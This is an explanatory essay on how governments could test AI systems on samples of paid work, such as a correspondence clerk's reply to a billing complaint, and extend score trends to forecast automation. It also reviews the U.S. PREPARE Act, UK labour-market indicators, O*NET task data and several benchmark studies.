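# National AI capability evaluations built from economic tasks, and the use of trend lines to anticipate later capability

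## Testing AI on the work people are paid to do

In a national AI capability evaluation built from economic tasks, a public body tests AI systems on samples of paid work, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's complaint, and publishes the results. The evaluators turn some of the tasks on an official list of those that make up a country's jobs into tests, and give the same tests to successive generations of AI systems. Plotting the scores against release dates produces a trend line, which can be extended to estimate what AI will be able to do some years from now.

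The idea has drawn official interest in the US and UK. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, has the stated purpose of forecasting AI's effect on workers. The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) lists measures of AI capability among the indicators the government wants to follow, alongside adoption rates, job postings and wages.

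### Why governments do not simply wait for the employment figures

Employment figures are published late. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, published figures for 18 occupations it regards as highly exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, as Julia Parker reported in *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles for a Response*. The newest figure was therefore already a year old. AI's effects on employment will probably take even longer to appear. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a 2026 Brookings review, predicts that any lasting impact will take years to show, because earlier technologies showed up in economic data only after businesses had adapted their processes to them.

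Once the figures arrive, they are hard to interpret. The Brookings review compares two findings. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll records, found that employment fell more among young workers in occupations with high AI exposure. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, using a public household survey, found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Interest rates make AI's effect even harder to isolate. The UK Government cites an argument from the Yale Budget Lab that US monetary policy began to tighten in early 2022, before the public had generative AI tools, and that the tightening hit finance, information and professional services, where AI exposure is also high.

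Testing the AI itself avoids this problem, because evaluators can see whether a model can write a usable letter without separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) make the same case for measuring capability directly, and call adoption and growth data "lagging indicators". GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

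The value of early notice is less clear. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, a 2024 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sam Manning argues that foresight would give governments time to plan retraining or redistribution. He concedes in a footnote that governments might not make better decisions with it, because economic policy is contested whatever the forecast.

### How O*NET describes a job

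Researchers need a list of the work done in an economy before they can test AI on it. Many use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes 923 occupations by the abilities, knowledge and duties each one involves.

Correspondence clerks, a small occupation with about 6,000 US employees in 2022, are a convenient example. O*NET's *Correspondence Clerks* page lists twenty task statements, each describing a duty specific to that occupation. One covers replies to customers who write in about damaged goods, overdue accounts, wrong bills or poor service. The page also lists work activities, broader kinds of behaviour that many occupations share. Replying to these customers falls under the detailed activity "Prepare business correspondence".

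Version 31.0 of O*NET contains 18,838 task statements, or about twenty per occupation. Each links to one or more of 2,087 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones, such as communicating with people outside the organisation. This grouping helps evaluators because clerks, secretaries, account managers and lawyers all write to clients, so a test based on a clerk's task can stand in for some of the others' work. But using it this way requires the large assumption that a model able to settle a billing complaint can also write a lawyer's letter of advice.

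Workers and occupational experts also rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency, so an evaluator can give more weight to a clerk's daily letters than to a yearly task. O*NET's *Task Statements* file labels a task "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0. The panels can be small, as in the file's sample entries for an engineering occupation, where 20 experts rated each task.

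### From a client letter to a forecast

The method has seven steps, which can all be illustrated with the example of a letter to an unhappy client. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) completed all seven in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, so their choices appear alongside the example.

1. List the economy's tasks. The client letter is one line among thousands. Mertens and colleagues started from the 18,786 task statements in an earlier release of the database.

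2. Sample them. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%. That left 11,768, and the published results cover 6,648 of them. Letter-writing is an obvious candidate to survive such a screen. Packing records for certified mail, another of the clerk's duties, is not.

3. Write the tests. "Reply to customers about wrong bills" is a duty, and nobody can answer it until someone invents a customer. A test might read: a client of six years says you charged her twice for a March delivery, your records show that she is right, and she wants a refund by Friday; write the reply. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 compose scenarios of about 150 words with all the necessary facts included, then asked people with experience of the occupation to reject any that seemed unrealistic.

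4. Choose a baseline, meaning the performance with which to compare the AI. The letter might have to be good enough to send without edits, as good as an average clerk's, or better than that. In the MIT study, across all models and tasks, 60% of answers met the lowest of these standards, 49.7% the middle one and 27% the highest.

5. Score successive AI systems. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each rater saw five answers to the same scenario, without being told that AI had written them. In office and administrative support, the group of occupations to which correspondence clerks belong, raters would have used 63.9% of answers as they stood.

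6. Fit a trend. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. (Other researchers plot the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.) A straight line through those two points would pass 100% during 2029, which is impossible, so Mertens and colleagues used an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears the ceiling.

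7. Read off a future level. If the pace holds, they project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on most of the tasks in their data, at the lowest of the three standards.

The last step is easy to check roughly by hand. A 60% success rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% is about 2.3 to 1. If the odds keep multiplying at that rate, they reach about 11 to 1 at the start of 2030, or 92%, which is inside the published range. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the odds will keep growing at that rate. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

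The percentage is the share of answers that an experienced worker would accept, on written scenarios that passed a screen for suitability to AI. It does not predict what share of clerks' letters AI will write in 2030, much less what share of clerks it will replace.

### Exposure, uplift and direct tests

Having AI do a task alone is only one way to measure it against work. Manning uses the term "automation evaluations" for forward-looking assessments of AI's potential to automate work and of the effects on labour markets. He reviews two established methods, exposure ratings and uplift experiments, and proposes that researchers pilot direct testing.

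An exposure rating is a judgement, usually from a task's description, that AI could help with the task. For the client letter, an expert or a language model reads the line in the database and answers yes or no, without any AI writing a letter. Manning and his co-authors counted a task as exposed if AI could double a worker's productivity at it, a much stricter test than the 10% saving in the MIT screen. Raters can cover every occupation in a country without running an experiment. The UK Government quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate that around 70% of UK workers are in occupations containing tasks that AI could perform or enhance, but warns that researchers have not extensively validated such indices against real outcomes. Manning points out that exposure studies conflict with one another, so at least some of them must be substantially wrong. In their favour, recent studies agree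 that better-paid work in the US is more exposed, and adoption data show a similar pattern across industries.

Uplift is the change in a person's output when they have AI, compared with people without it. To measure it here, researchers would give an AI system to a randomly chosen half of the clerks and compare the speed and quality of the two groups' letters. In one such experiment on professional writing, according to Manning's summary, AI reduced the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. In another, programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task in 55.8% less time. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the task in question, but the experiments are expensive, so they tend to cover a single occupation or a handful of tasks. They also become outdated quickly, and the productivity studies that the UK Government collected all predate the more advanced reasoning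 models and agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves). Uplift also depends on the person and the model together, so a model that never produces a sendable letter could still save a clerk half an hour on each one.

In direct testing, the model does the task without a human worker. Manning's example, which is close to the client letter, is to give a model a representative set of professional emails to write, such as a polite rejection, a scheduling note and a workshop invitation, and judge the drafts. He expected it to be difficult to turn terse task descriptions into clear prompts and to find reliable ways to rate the answers. He thought the exercise would be pointless for physical work and for complex tasks like leadership.

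The method is especially useful for forecasting because evaluators can put the same questions to old and new models. The MIT raters began work in September 2025 but also scored models from 2023, so a single survey could produce a trend. An uplift experiment would need a new group of workers for each model.

Direct tests do not measure how much faster a clerk works with AI, or how long someone spends checking the draft. They also favour tasks that fit in a prompt. Mertens and colleagues supplied every relevant fact and accepted only text in return, which excluded work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with a colleague. They also still relied partly on exposure ratings, using GPT-4's judgement to remove 37% of the tasks before any model had attempted one.

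### Why capability is not the same as economic effect

Even if the models wrote every test letter perfectly, the number of correspondence clerks might hardly change. Manning lists five things that the two older methods, exposure ratings and uplift experiments, cannot predict: barriers to adoption, changes in demand, the complexity of real jobs, future AI progress, and new tasks or new ways of producing the same thing. A trend line from direct tests is an attempt to predict future progress, but direct tests also leave out adoption, demand and new tasks.

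According to *How close is AI to taking my job*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models matched human experts on GDPval shortly after its release, while AI's actual economic impact remained muted. This is evidence that high scores can come without a large economic effect. Because the models the essay considered, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been overtaken, it is little evidence of how large the effect is now.

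Adoption is the most familiar reason for the gap. The test letter came with the client's history attached, but a real firm has to connect the model to its billing records, satisfy its lawyers, train its staff and decide who is responsible for a mistaken refund. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that these last-mile costs may burden smaller firms most. Citing survey figures from 2025, the UK Government reported that around one in five firms used or planned to use AI, and that in firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it.

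Higher productivity can raise or lower employment and pay, depending on demand. If a clerk who answered 20 letters a day can now answer 40, the firm needs just as many clerks only if it has twice as many letters worth answering. Manning gives the example of copy editors, who might earn more by taking on extra assignments or earn less as the price of each one falls. The outcome depends on how much more editing customers buy at the lower price, which neither capability scores nor productivity figures measure.

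New tasks are the hardest to allow for, because the tests come from a list of work that people already do. AI can also make an existing task unnecessary without automating it, as electric light did with the lamplighter's round. For example, a firm might let customers correct their own bills through an AI agent, and then nobody would need to write billing letters, however well or badly models do on letter-writing. New work can also add jobs, and the Brookings review notes that newly created occupations contributed to employment growth in earlier waves of technology. O*NET's managers try to keep the database current. Version 31.0 includes 338 "emerging tasks", which are new and revised statements that they propose for future data collection.

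## What governments have proposed and begun

By 2021, researchers in AI governance were urging governments to measure AI for themselves. They argued that traditional regulation could not keep up with the technology, and that governments would notice harmful systems or strategically important new abilities sooner if they routinely tracked what AI systems could do and what effects they had. They also suggested some pilot projects, though their proposal concerned AI in general rather than jobs. The US and UK governments have since started to collect a good deal of data on AI and work, but most of it describes workers and firms, and very little comes from testing AI.

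### Proposals for public benchmarks

Two proposals from 2025 would have the US government take charge of benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* recommends a federal benchmarking hub, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, or elsewhere in government. The hub would maintain a portfolio of important tests and write regular reports for policymakers on AI's capabilities and limitations. The foundation also recommends that the government work with existing benchmark organisations. It has an interest in this recommendation because it makes tests itself, but the advice still seems sensible because so much of the expertise is outside government.

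*Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), is more detailed. It proposes an office called TELOS, initially inside an agency such as NIST, with about ten programme managers and $50 million for a one-year pilot. Half the money would pay for five tests at $5 million each, and half for staff, workshops and outside experts. TELOS would commission the tests from other organisations, endorse them and host a public leaderboard. Most would test scientific tasks, such as predicting from early data whether a drug will succeed in its final clinical trials.

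IFP wants benchmarks mainly as a way to steer AI research. It quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, as saying that "what we measure is what we get more of". Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best score rose from no more than 2% to 25% within months. Encouraging such progress is the purpose of a drug discovery benchmark, but it makes automation harder to forecast, because companies that aim at a test may raise their models' scores faster than the models improve at the job. A public leaderboard for clerical work might also speed up the automation that officials were trying to anticipate.

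### The PREPARE Act's prize for tests of AI at work

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, comes closer to the method, at least in its early steps. Section 201 would require the director of NIST to start at least one prize competition within 270 days of the bill becoming law. Contestants would develop "benchmarks or similar reproducible methods" for measuring AI's ability to automate or augment tasks or occupations. The primary purpose must be to improve forecasts of AI's effects on workers and their need for retraining.

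NIST could divide the competition into categories by occupation or by type of AI ability. In choosing them, the director would have to consider how informative each would be about the labour market, based on factors such as how many people would be affected and how easily they could find other work. Correspondence clerks are a small occupation, but a test of replying to customers would also be informative about larger ones.

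The director would also have to consider whether a test would complement existing ones, and whether private funders spend too little on it relative to its public value. The second criterion is a good one because, as IFP points out, industry favours benchmarks that help with its immediate products. Companies that sell programming tools have much more reason to fund programming tests than to find out how well AI handles a council's housing correspondence.

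The bill names two flaws that the director should try to avoid. One is hard-to-detect contamination, where test items or their answers have got into a system's training data. The other is a low ceiling, which soon leaves the best systems bunched near the top. Contamination makes progress look too fast on a trend line, while a low ceiling hides progress. The director must also consider other common problems, including any that experts and the public raise, but the bill does not mention unrepresentative tasks. A benchmark could avoid both named flaws and still cover only the parts of a job that fit in a prompt.

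The bill authorises $7 million for this work over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, about 13% of its $53.5 million total. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At IFP's price of $5 million per test, it would pay for one test and part of another. Tests can cost less, and IFP gives the example of TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of work in a simulated software company that took 3,000 hours and nearly $1 million in labour. Even at that cost, the money would cover only a small fraction of the occupations in O*NET. It would also have to fund any grants NIST awarded for training graders, checking that they agree and maintaining the tests.

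A more serious gap is that the bill would pay for the creation of tests, under section 201, but would not require anyone to run them. One of its stated purposes is to measure AI's "evolving capabilities", yet neither NIST nor the Department of Labor would have to run the winning benchmarks on each new generation of models, publish the scores or fit a trend line.

### Forecasts for at least 15 occupations

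Section 301 is the most expensive part of the bill, at $18 million. The Secretary of Labor would publish a list of at least 15 occupations for which a deeper analysis of AI's effects would be highly valuable, and update it at least every two years. Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) or another body the Secretary chooses would forecast employment in every listed occupation over the next two, four and eight years.

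The forecasts would normally be ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile. A forecast of 4,500 to 5,500 clerks would mean a 20% chance of fewer than 4,500, a 20% chance of more than 5,500 and a 60% chance of something in between.

This would be a departure for BLS, which already projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the agency assumes that technology will progress much as it has in the past, and makes conservative adjustments where there is convincing evidence for a change. It says this assumption has generally proven strong, partly because businesses take time to absorb new tools, but acknowledges that AI might speed up progress. BLS also says its projections describe what would happen if its assumptions held, and are not forecasts. The Senate bill would require the forecaster to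 allow for the chance that such assumptions are wrong.

The ranges might need to be wide. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* contrasts economists who expect only modest near-term effects on employment with AI developers and other economists who warn of possible large-scale effects within one to five years. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also published Manning's post.)

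Along with each range, the forecaster must publish at least one reference forecast, which the bill calls a "benchmark forecast", so that evaluators can compare the official forecast with it. The reference forecast may come from a language model or from extending a trend. That trend would be in employment, such as the number of clerks in past years, not in AI test scores.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the official employment figures come out, the Secretary would have 120 days to score each forecast using a "proper scoring rule", which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Some obvious rules aren't proper. If forecasters earned a point whenever the true number fell inside their range, they could earn it every time by predicting between zero and a million clerks.

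The bill leaves the choice of rule open. A common one for ranges is the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the formula is:

score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Suppose that BLS forecasts 4,500 to 5,500 clerks in two years' time, while a reference forecast that extends the past trend gives 5,300 to 5,900. (These numbers are invented.)

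| Clerks employed after two years | BLS's score | Reference forecast's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 5,200 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 4,300 | 2,000 | 5,600 |

The trend forecast does much better than the BLS projection if employment stays at 5,600, but far worse if employment falls to 4,300, because the trend's range was narrow and did not include that figure.

The multiplier of five makes the rule proper. Raising the bottom of a range by ten jobs always saves ten points by narrowing it, but adds fifty points if the outcome falls below the range, so it is worth doing only when the chance of that is less than one in five. Forecasters therefore do best by setting the bottom where they see a 20% chance of a lower number and the top where they see a 20% chance of a higher one. In practice, an evaluator would probably use percentages instead of numbers of jobs. Otherwise a small miss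 in an occupation with a million workers would outweigh any miss on the clerks.

The evaluation must also cover calibration, meaning whether outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges about as often as they should. A report on 15 occupations would contain 45 forecasts, so about 27 outcomes should fall inside their ranges. This count would be weaker evidence than one from 45 independent forecasts, because the forecasts would tend to fail together. If AI agents suddenly became much better at office work, employment might drop below most of the clerical ranges at once, and a fairly competent forecaster would score very badly.

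Another weakness is that the forecaster chooses its own reference forecast, so it could pick one that is easy to beat. The bill mitigates this by requiring the forecaster to publish its methods and the Secretary to keep a public archive, which would let outsiders repeat the comparison with a stronger reference forecast. The ranges must also leave out future shocks unrelated to AI, such as recessions, wars and pandemics. If one of these distorts the results, the Secretary must try to adjust for it, which brings back the problem of separating AI's effects from those of the wider economy.

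Most of the eight-year forecasts might never be scored, because the duty to evaluate forecasts ends ten years after the bill becomes law. If the department took all the time the bill allows, the first of these forecasts would run until about nine years and two months after that date, and occupational figures can take a year to appear.

### Why employment forecasts are not enough

Section 302 is the only part of the bill that mentions forecasting AI's own performance. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, would run a recurring forecasting competition with $6 million in authorised funding. At least every six months, it would release short-horizon questions and score the answers, giving credit for informative reasoning as well as accuracy. The questions may cover models' benchmark scores, AI adoption, employment and layoffs, but the bill does not require any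 about benchmarks. If the foundation included them, forecasters might predict what share of billing complaints the best model will handle acceptably by next June.

The official forecasts would therefore be of employment, and AI's capability would affect them only through the forecaster's judgement. This makes sense because officials spend retraining money on workers in particular occupations, and they cannot work out from a model's score on billing letters how many clerks will need retraining.

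But employment also depends on adoption and demand. Suppose BLS forecasts a 20% fall in the number of clerks, and the number does not change. The models may have stopped improving, in which case officials could worry less, or they may have improved as expected but firms were slow to buy them, in which case the job losses might still come. Without a separate forecast of capability, officials would struggle to tell which had happened. An accurate employment forecast could also mislead them if the forecaster had overestimated AI's progress and underestimated how quickly firms would adopt it.

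Evaluators can also check capability forecasts much sooner than employment forecasts. They can check a forecast of test scores as soon as new models come out, whereas the earliest score for an employment forecast would come after two years plus the wait for official figures. Section 301 of the U.S. Senate bill would allow BLS to connect the two through "conditional forecasts". For example, BLS could make one forecast of employment among clerks if models reach a 90% success rate on the clerks' letters by 2029, and another if they do not. Requiring such forecasts for a few occupations would be more valuable than adding a sixteenth occupation to the list.

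### Where the bill stands

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 3 December 2025. It was still there in July 2026, with no amendments on file. Later that month, Jim Banks, the Republican who introduced it, chaired a subcommittee hearing at which he and the Democrat John Hickenlooper urged their colleagues to support the bill.

According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the expert witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment and asked for better data on workers and firms. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, for instance, wanted employers' wage records to include occupations, and wanted surveys of firms' AI use to be linked to their actual hiring and pay. The discussion Roll Call reported hardly touched on testing AI.

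The proposals could also become law through the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. It contains sections with the same titles as the Senate bill's sections 201, 301 and 302. These are a small part of the draft, which also covers AI safety audits, cybersecurity and education.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills from the year to March 2026, including the PREPARE Act, and questions whether anyone can reliably make the measurements they require, such as attributing layoffs to AI or identifying the workers likely to lose their jobs. The criticism about layoffs applies to section 204 of the PREPARE Act, which would have employers estimate what percentage of a mass layoff was due to AI. The tests in section 201 are less open to this criticism because graders can read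 the work they are judging, such as a letter, even if they disagree about whether it is good enough.

### Britain's indicators and its AI Economics Institute

The UK assessment of January 2026 proposes six groups of indicators for regular monitoring, the first of which is AI capability. The suggested measures for it are the length and complexity of tasks that agents can complete by themselves, and benchmark performance across different fields. As proposed, this is closer to a capability trend than anything in section 301 of the American bill. But the UK Government describes the examples as illustrative, sets no date for the first update and makes publication subject to agreement across government. The assessment also includes no provision for scoring forecasts.

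The capability figures in the assessment come from outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months in fields such as coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GDPval found that the best model matched or beat human experts in nearly half of cases. Using existing figures takes few resources, and these sources were reasonable, but the government's picture of AI capability therefore depends on what others choose to test. One of them, OpenAI, also sells AI.

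In June 2026 the UK government announced the AI Economics Institute, a larger organisation that would take over the work. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute belongs jointly to the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and absorbs the unit responsible for the January indicators. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. The institute will provide evidence but will not set policy.

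The UK government's prospectus *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) notes that current estimates of AI's potential impact focus largely on exposure, and calls for evidence on how firms actually use AI. It skips a useful stage between the two, which is testing directly what AI can do. Such tests could give early warning by revealing work that AI can do but that few firms have yet given it.

In its prospectus, the new institute promises dashboards on AI adoption and economic impacts but lists no tests of AI on tasks. The prospectus covers capability mainly in its plans for scenarios, which include how AI's abilities might develop. The institute intends to work on the scenarios with several other bodies, including the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, which has piloted tests of workplace tasks. The capability indicators may still appear, since the new institute also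 inherited the earlier unit's work programme.

### The US Labor Department's hub and exposure ratings

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the Department of Labor with creating an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub does not depend on the PREPARE Act, though section 103 of the act would write it into law for four years. In April 2026 the department hoped to launch it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told FedScoop that there was "a lot of speculation of what AI may do". He wanted to ground the discussion in evidence of what was already happening to adoption, productivity and the demand for jobs and skills.

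The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, along with recruitment agencies, payroll companies and large employers such as Walmart. Anthropic is not on the list, although it has agreed to work with the British institute. The partners' private data should reveal changes in hiring sooner than official surveys do, but it cannot reveal an AI capability before anyone uses it. The Action Plan also gives the hub the task of planning for scenarios with different levels of AI impact, and a capability trend would be an obvious input.

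BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. It combines five outside sources. Three are ratings of what AI could do in each occupation, and two are measures of what people use AI for, one based on Anthropic's Claude and the other on Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converts every score into a percentile rank, takes the median rank among the ratings and the median among the usage measures, and uses an algorithm to group similar occupations.

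BLS says that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. It also warns that the three ratings reflect AI from mid-2023 or earlier. That is a severe limitation by late 2026. Newer ratings would help, but they would not make the ranking a trend line, because percentile ranks only compare occupations with one another. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, all the ranks would stay the same. A trend line requires an absolute measure, such as the share of letters that an experienced clerk would send without edits.

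### What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the obvious federal body to test AI models. The PREPARE Act mentions it only once, as one of the bodies to invite to a planning workshop. The US House of Representatives draft would give the center a statutory basis and a long list of duties, which indicate how its supporters in Congress see its job.

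The center's proposed duties mainly concern security. It would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, look for vulnerabilities in the foreign ones, and help write voluntary standards against threats such as model theft and tampering. It would also catalogue existing AI metrics and test how well they work. The duty closest to tracking a capability trend is monitoring overall AI progress in the US and among its competitors, including progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence".

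None of these duties involves a sample of occupational tasks. The draft deals with tests of automation separately, in its title on the workforce. The center's remit is security and general AI progress, so to measure AI against the economy's work, it would need either a generous reading of "overall trends" or a new instruction. A new instruction would make some sense, since the center's staff would already be evaluating the same models.

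### Who holds the tests, who pays and who gets access

The proposals differ a good deal in their practical arrangements.

| Programme | Who would hold the tests | Who would pay | Access to AI models or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, section 201 | Not specified; contestants and grant recipients would develop them | Commerce Department, up to $7 million over five years | No provision for access to models |
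| IFP's TELOS | Outside groups would build and run them; TELOS would host the leaderboard | Federal government, $50 million for the pilot | Relies on AI developers adopting the tests |
| UK AI Economics Institute | None listed | UK government | Shared insights on AI use from four AI companies, plus data from employers |
| US Labor Department hub | None listed | Department of Labor; the Senate bill would add no new money | Data and insights from 41 partners |
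| CAISI, under the House draft | The center, for its own evaluations | Commerce Department | Public or voluntarily provided information, plus audit reports |

Somebody has to keep the test items secret, or they will end up in training data. The Senate bill warns of contamination but does not assign this job to anyone. If NIST published the winning tests in full, anyone could check the scores, but the tests might soon be useless for measuring a trend. If the winners kept them private, an official measure would depend on an outside group, possibly one that also sells services to AI companies. The best compromise is probably for NIST to hold most of the items privately and publish a sample.

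A government can pay to use publicly sold models like any other customer, but unreleased models are harder to access. Section 202 of the PREPARE Act would encourage companies to voluntarily share data on AI adoption and use, but not the models themselves. In return, companies would get public recognition and a guarantee that the government would not use their data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust action. A similar guarantee might persuade developers to submit unreleased models for economic tests.

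The US government has already begun to seek early access to models for other reasons. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump's administration issued an executive order that month calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. If officials added work tasks to such a review, they could add a point to the trend line before the model was released to the public. They would still depend on the companies' cooperation, and a developer that held back its strongest system would make progress look slower than it was.

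Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can give it a new test. A public body that wanted a trend stretching back several years would therefore have to arrange continued access to retired models. Failing that, it could start testing soon and keep every answer, so that future graders could mark old and new answers together.

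## Choosing which tasks to test and counting what is left out

Nobody is likely to write a test for every task in the economy. TheAgentCompany, the benchmark of simulated office work, cost nearly $1 million for 175 tasks, or a little under $6,000 each. At that price, one test for each of the 18,838 task statements in O*NET would cost roughly $100 million, while the PREPARE Act would authorise $7 million for benchmarks. An evaluator therefore has to choose a sample and measure how much of the country's work it leaves out.

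### How broadly to describe the work

An evaluator could base a test on any level of O*NET, from the correspondence clerk's task statement about wrong bills up to the broad activity of communicating with people outside the organisation. A result for the broad activity would apply to most office jobs, but no single test could represent both a refund letter and a press conference. Testing the clerk's task would measure something specific, but the result may apply to very few people besides correspondence clerks.

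In a chapter for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, Dorsey and Oppler call this a trade-off between "fidelity" and "generalisability". They use professional exams to illustrate the drawback of fidelity. One well-known certification exam in human resources has 160 questions. If each of the roughly 1,000 occupations in O*NET had an exam that long, experts would have to judge whether AI could answer about 160,000 questions, and most of those judgments would reveal little about any other occupation.

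One proposal is to choose one occupation from each of O*NET's 23 job families, which reduces the number of questions to 3,680. Panels of computer scientists, occupational psychologists and workers would then judge AI's ability at every level, from exam questions and task statements up to the broadest activities. If the broad judgements agreed with the specific ones, evaluators could use broad judgements for occupations outside the sample. If not, they would still need to collect specific judgements.

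This is a sensible way to settle the question, and it would work at least as well with direct tests. An evaluator could give a model business-letter tasks from twenty occupations and check whether its scores on some predict its scores on the rest. Dorsey and Oppler say that expert judgements need checking against what AI systems actually do.

Choosing occupations that already have certification exams is a weakness of their plan. Few cleaners or shop assistants take these exams, so the sample would probably over-represent the more professional jobs in each family.

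Broad descriptions are also easy to apply to almost anything. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their survey of workers with measures based on chat logs, and found that those measures tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that span many occupations. Evaluators who sort test items by broad activity could make the same mistake. If a model can look up a train time, they could give it credit for part of every job that involves "getting information". O*NET's 2,087 detailed activities are probably the best level for drawing a sample, since most are specific enough to suggest a test and there are few enough to sample well.

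### Britain's pilot with four broad activities

In *AI and the future of work*, the UK's AI Security Institute started instead from O*NET's broadest level, its 41 general activities. O*NET sorts these into four groups: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. The researchers chose the activity in each group that was found in the most occupations. They then worked with outside experts to write one realistic task for each activity, and made sure that none required specialist knowledge.

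To measure uplift, the pilot recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave a randomly chosen group access to a leading language model from early 2025. The other group worked without AI. An AI grader marked every answer against a rubric for the task, and people marked some of the answers as a check. The last column of the table shows how well the AI and human graders agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

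| Activity | Points scored with AI | Time taken | Points per minute | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No significant change | No significant change | 0.822 |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices, parts and equipment | +23% | No significant change | No significant change | 0.919 |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | 0.693 |
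| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | No significant change | −42% | +102% | 0.841 |
| All four | +25% | No significant change | +61% | |

The institute attributes the planning result to the task, which required participants to write forward-looking strategic proposals. The other three tasks had closed questions about data, which suit AI better. This explanation is plausible, but AI may still have helped with planning. The overall gain of 25% is larger than either of the two significant gains, so at least one of the other two tasks almost certainly had an estimated gain above 25% that was too uncertain to be significant. Human and AI graders also agreed least on planning, and inconsistent marking makes a real gain harder to detect.

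The sample was small for four tasks, and the institute calls its results preliminary. The points-per-minute figures also depend on treating a score of 10 in five minutes as equal to a score of 20 in ten, which few clients with a serious complaint would accept.

A bigger problem for a national measure is that the four activities can be present in an occupation without mattering much to it. The institute notes that they are present in all 412 of the UK's occupational groups, but those groups include hairdressers and clergy, who presumably spend very little time specifying technical equipment. Removing specialist knowledge made the tasks relevant to more occupations, but it also removed most of what a pharmacist contributes when interpreting a prescription for a patient. The institute acknowledges that it cannot say whether gains on isolated tasks would make whole occupations much more productive.

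It planned to extend the method to more activities and to have AI agents attempt the same tasks with minimal human input. The second plan is better suited to producing a trend line, since testing each new model would not require another 500 people.

### Letting workers choose what to hand over

Another approach is to test the tasks that workers would like AI to do. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, built a database of these preferences called WORKBank. They kept only tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. They asked workers to suppose that an AI system could do a task completely, and to rate from 1 to 5 "how much do you want it to do it for you". Before answering, workers had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

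After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, the researchers had ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned some of these preferences into tests in *JobBench*. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and discarded duties they could not digitize or evaluate. The benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

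The selection rule affects what the tests contain. GDPval, which chose its occupations mainly by total wages, tests AI on a reporter's work by having it edit a story from a pre-assembled packet of sources. Reporters most wanted to delegate checking facts against source material, so JobBench provides several years of water-quality data, along with official guidance, and tests whether AI can work out which communities are at risk.

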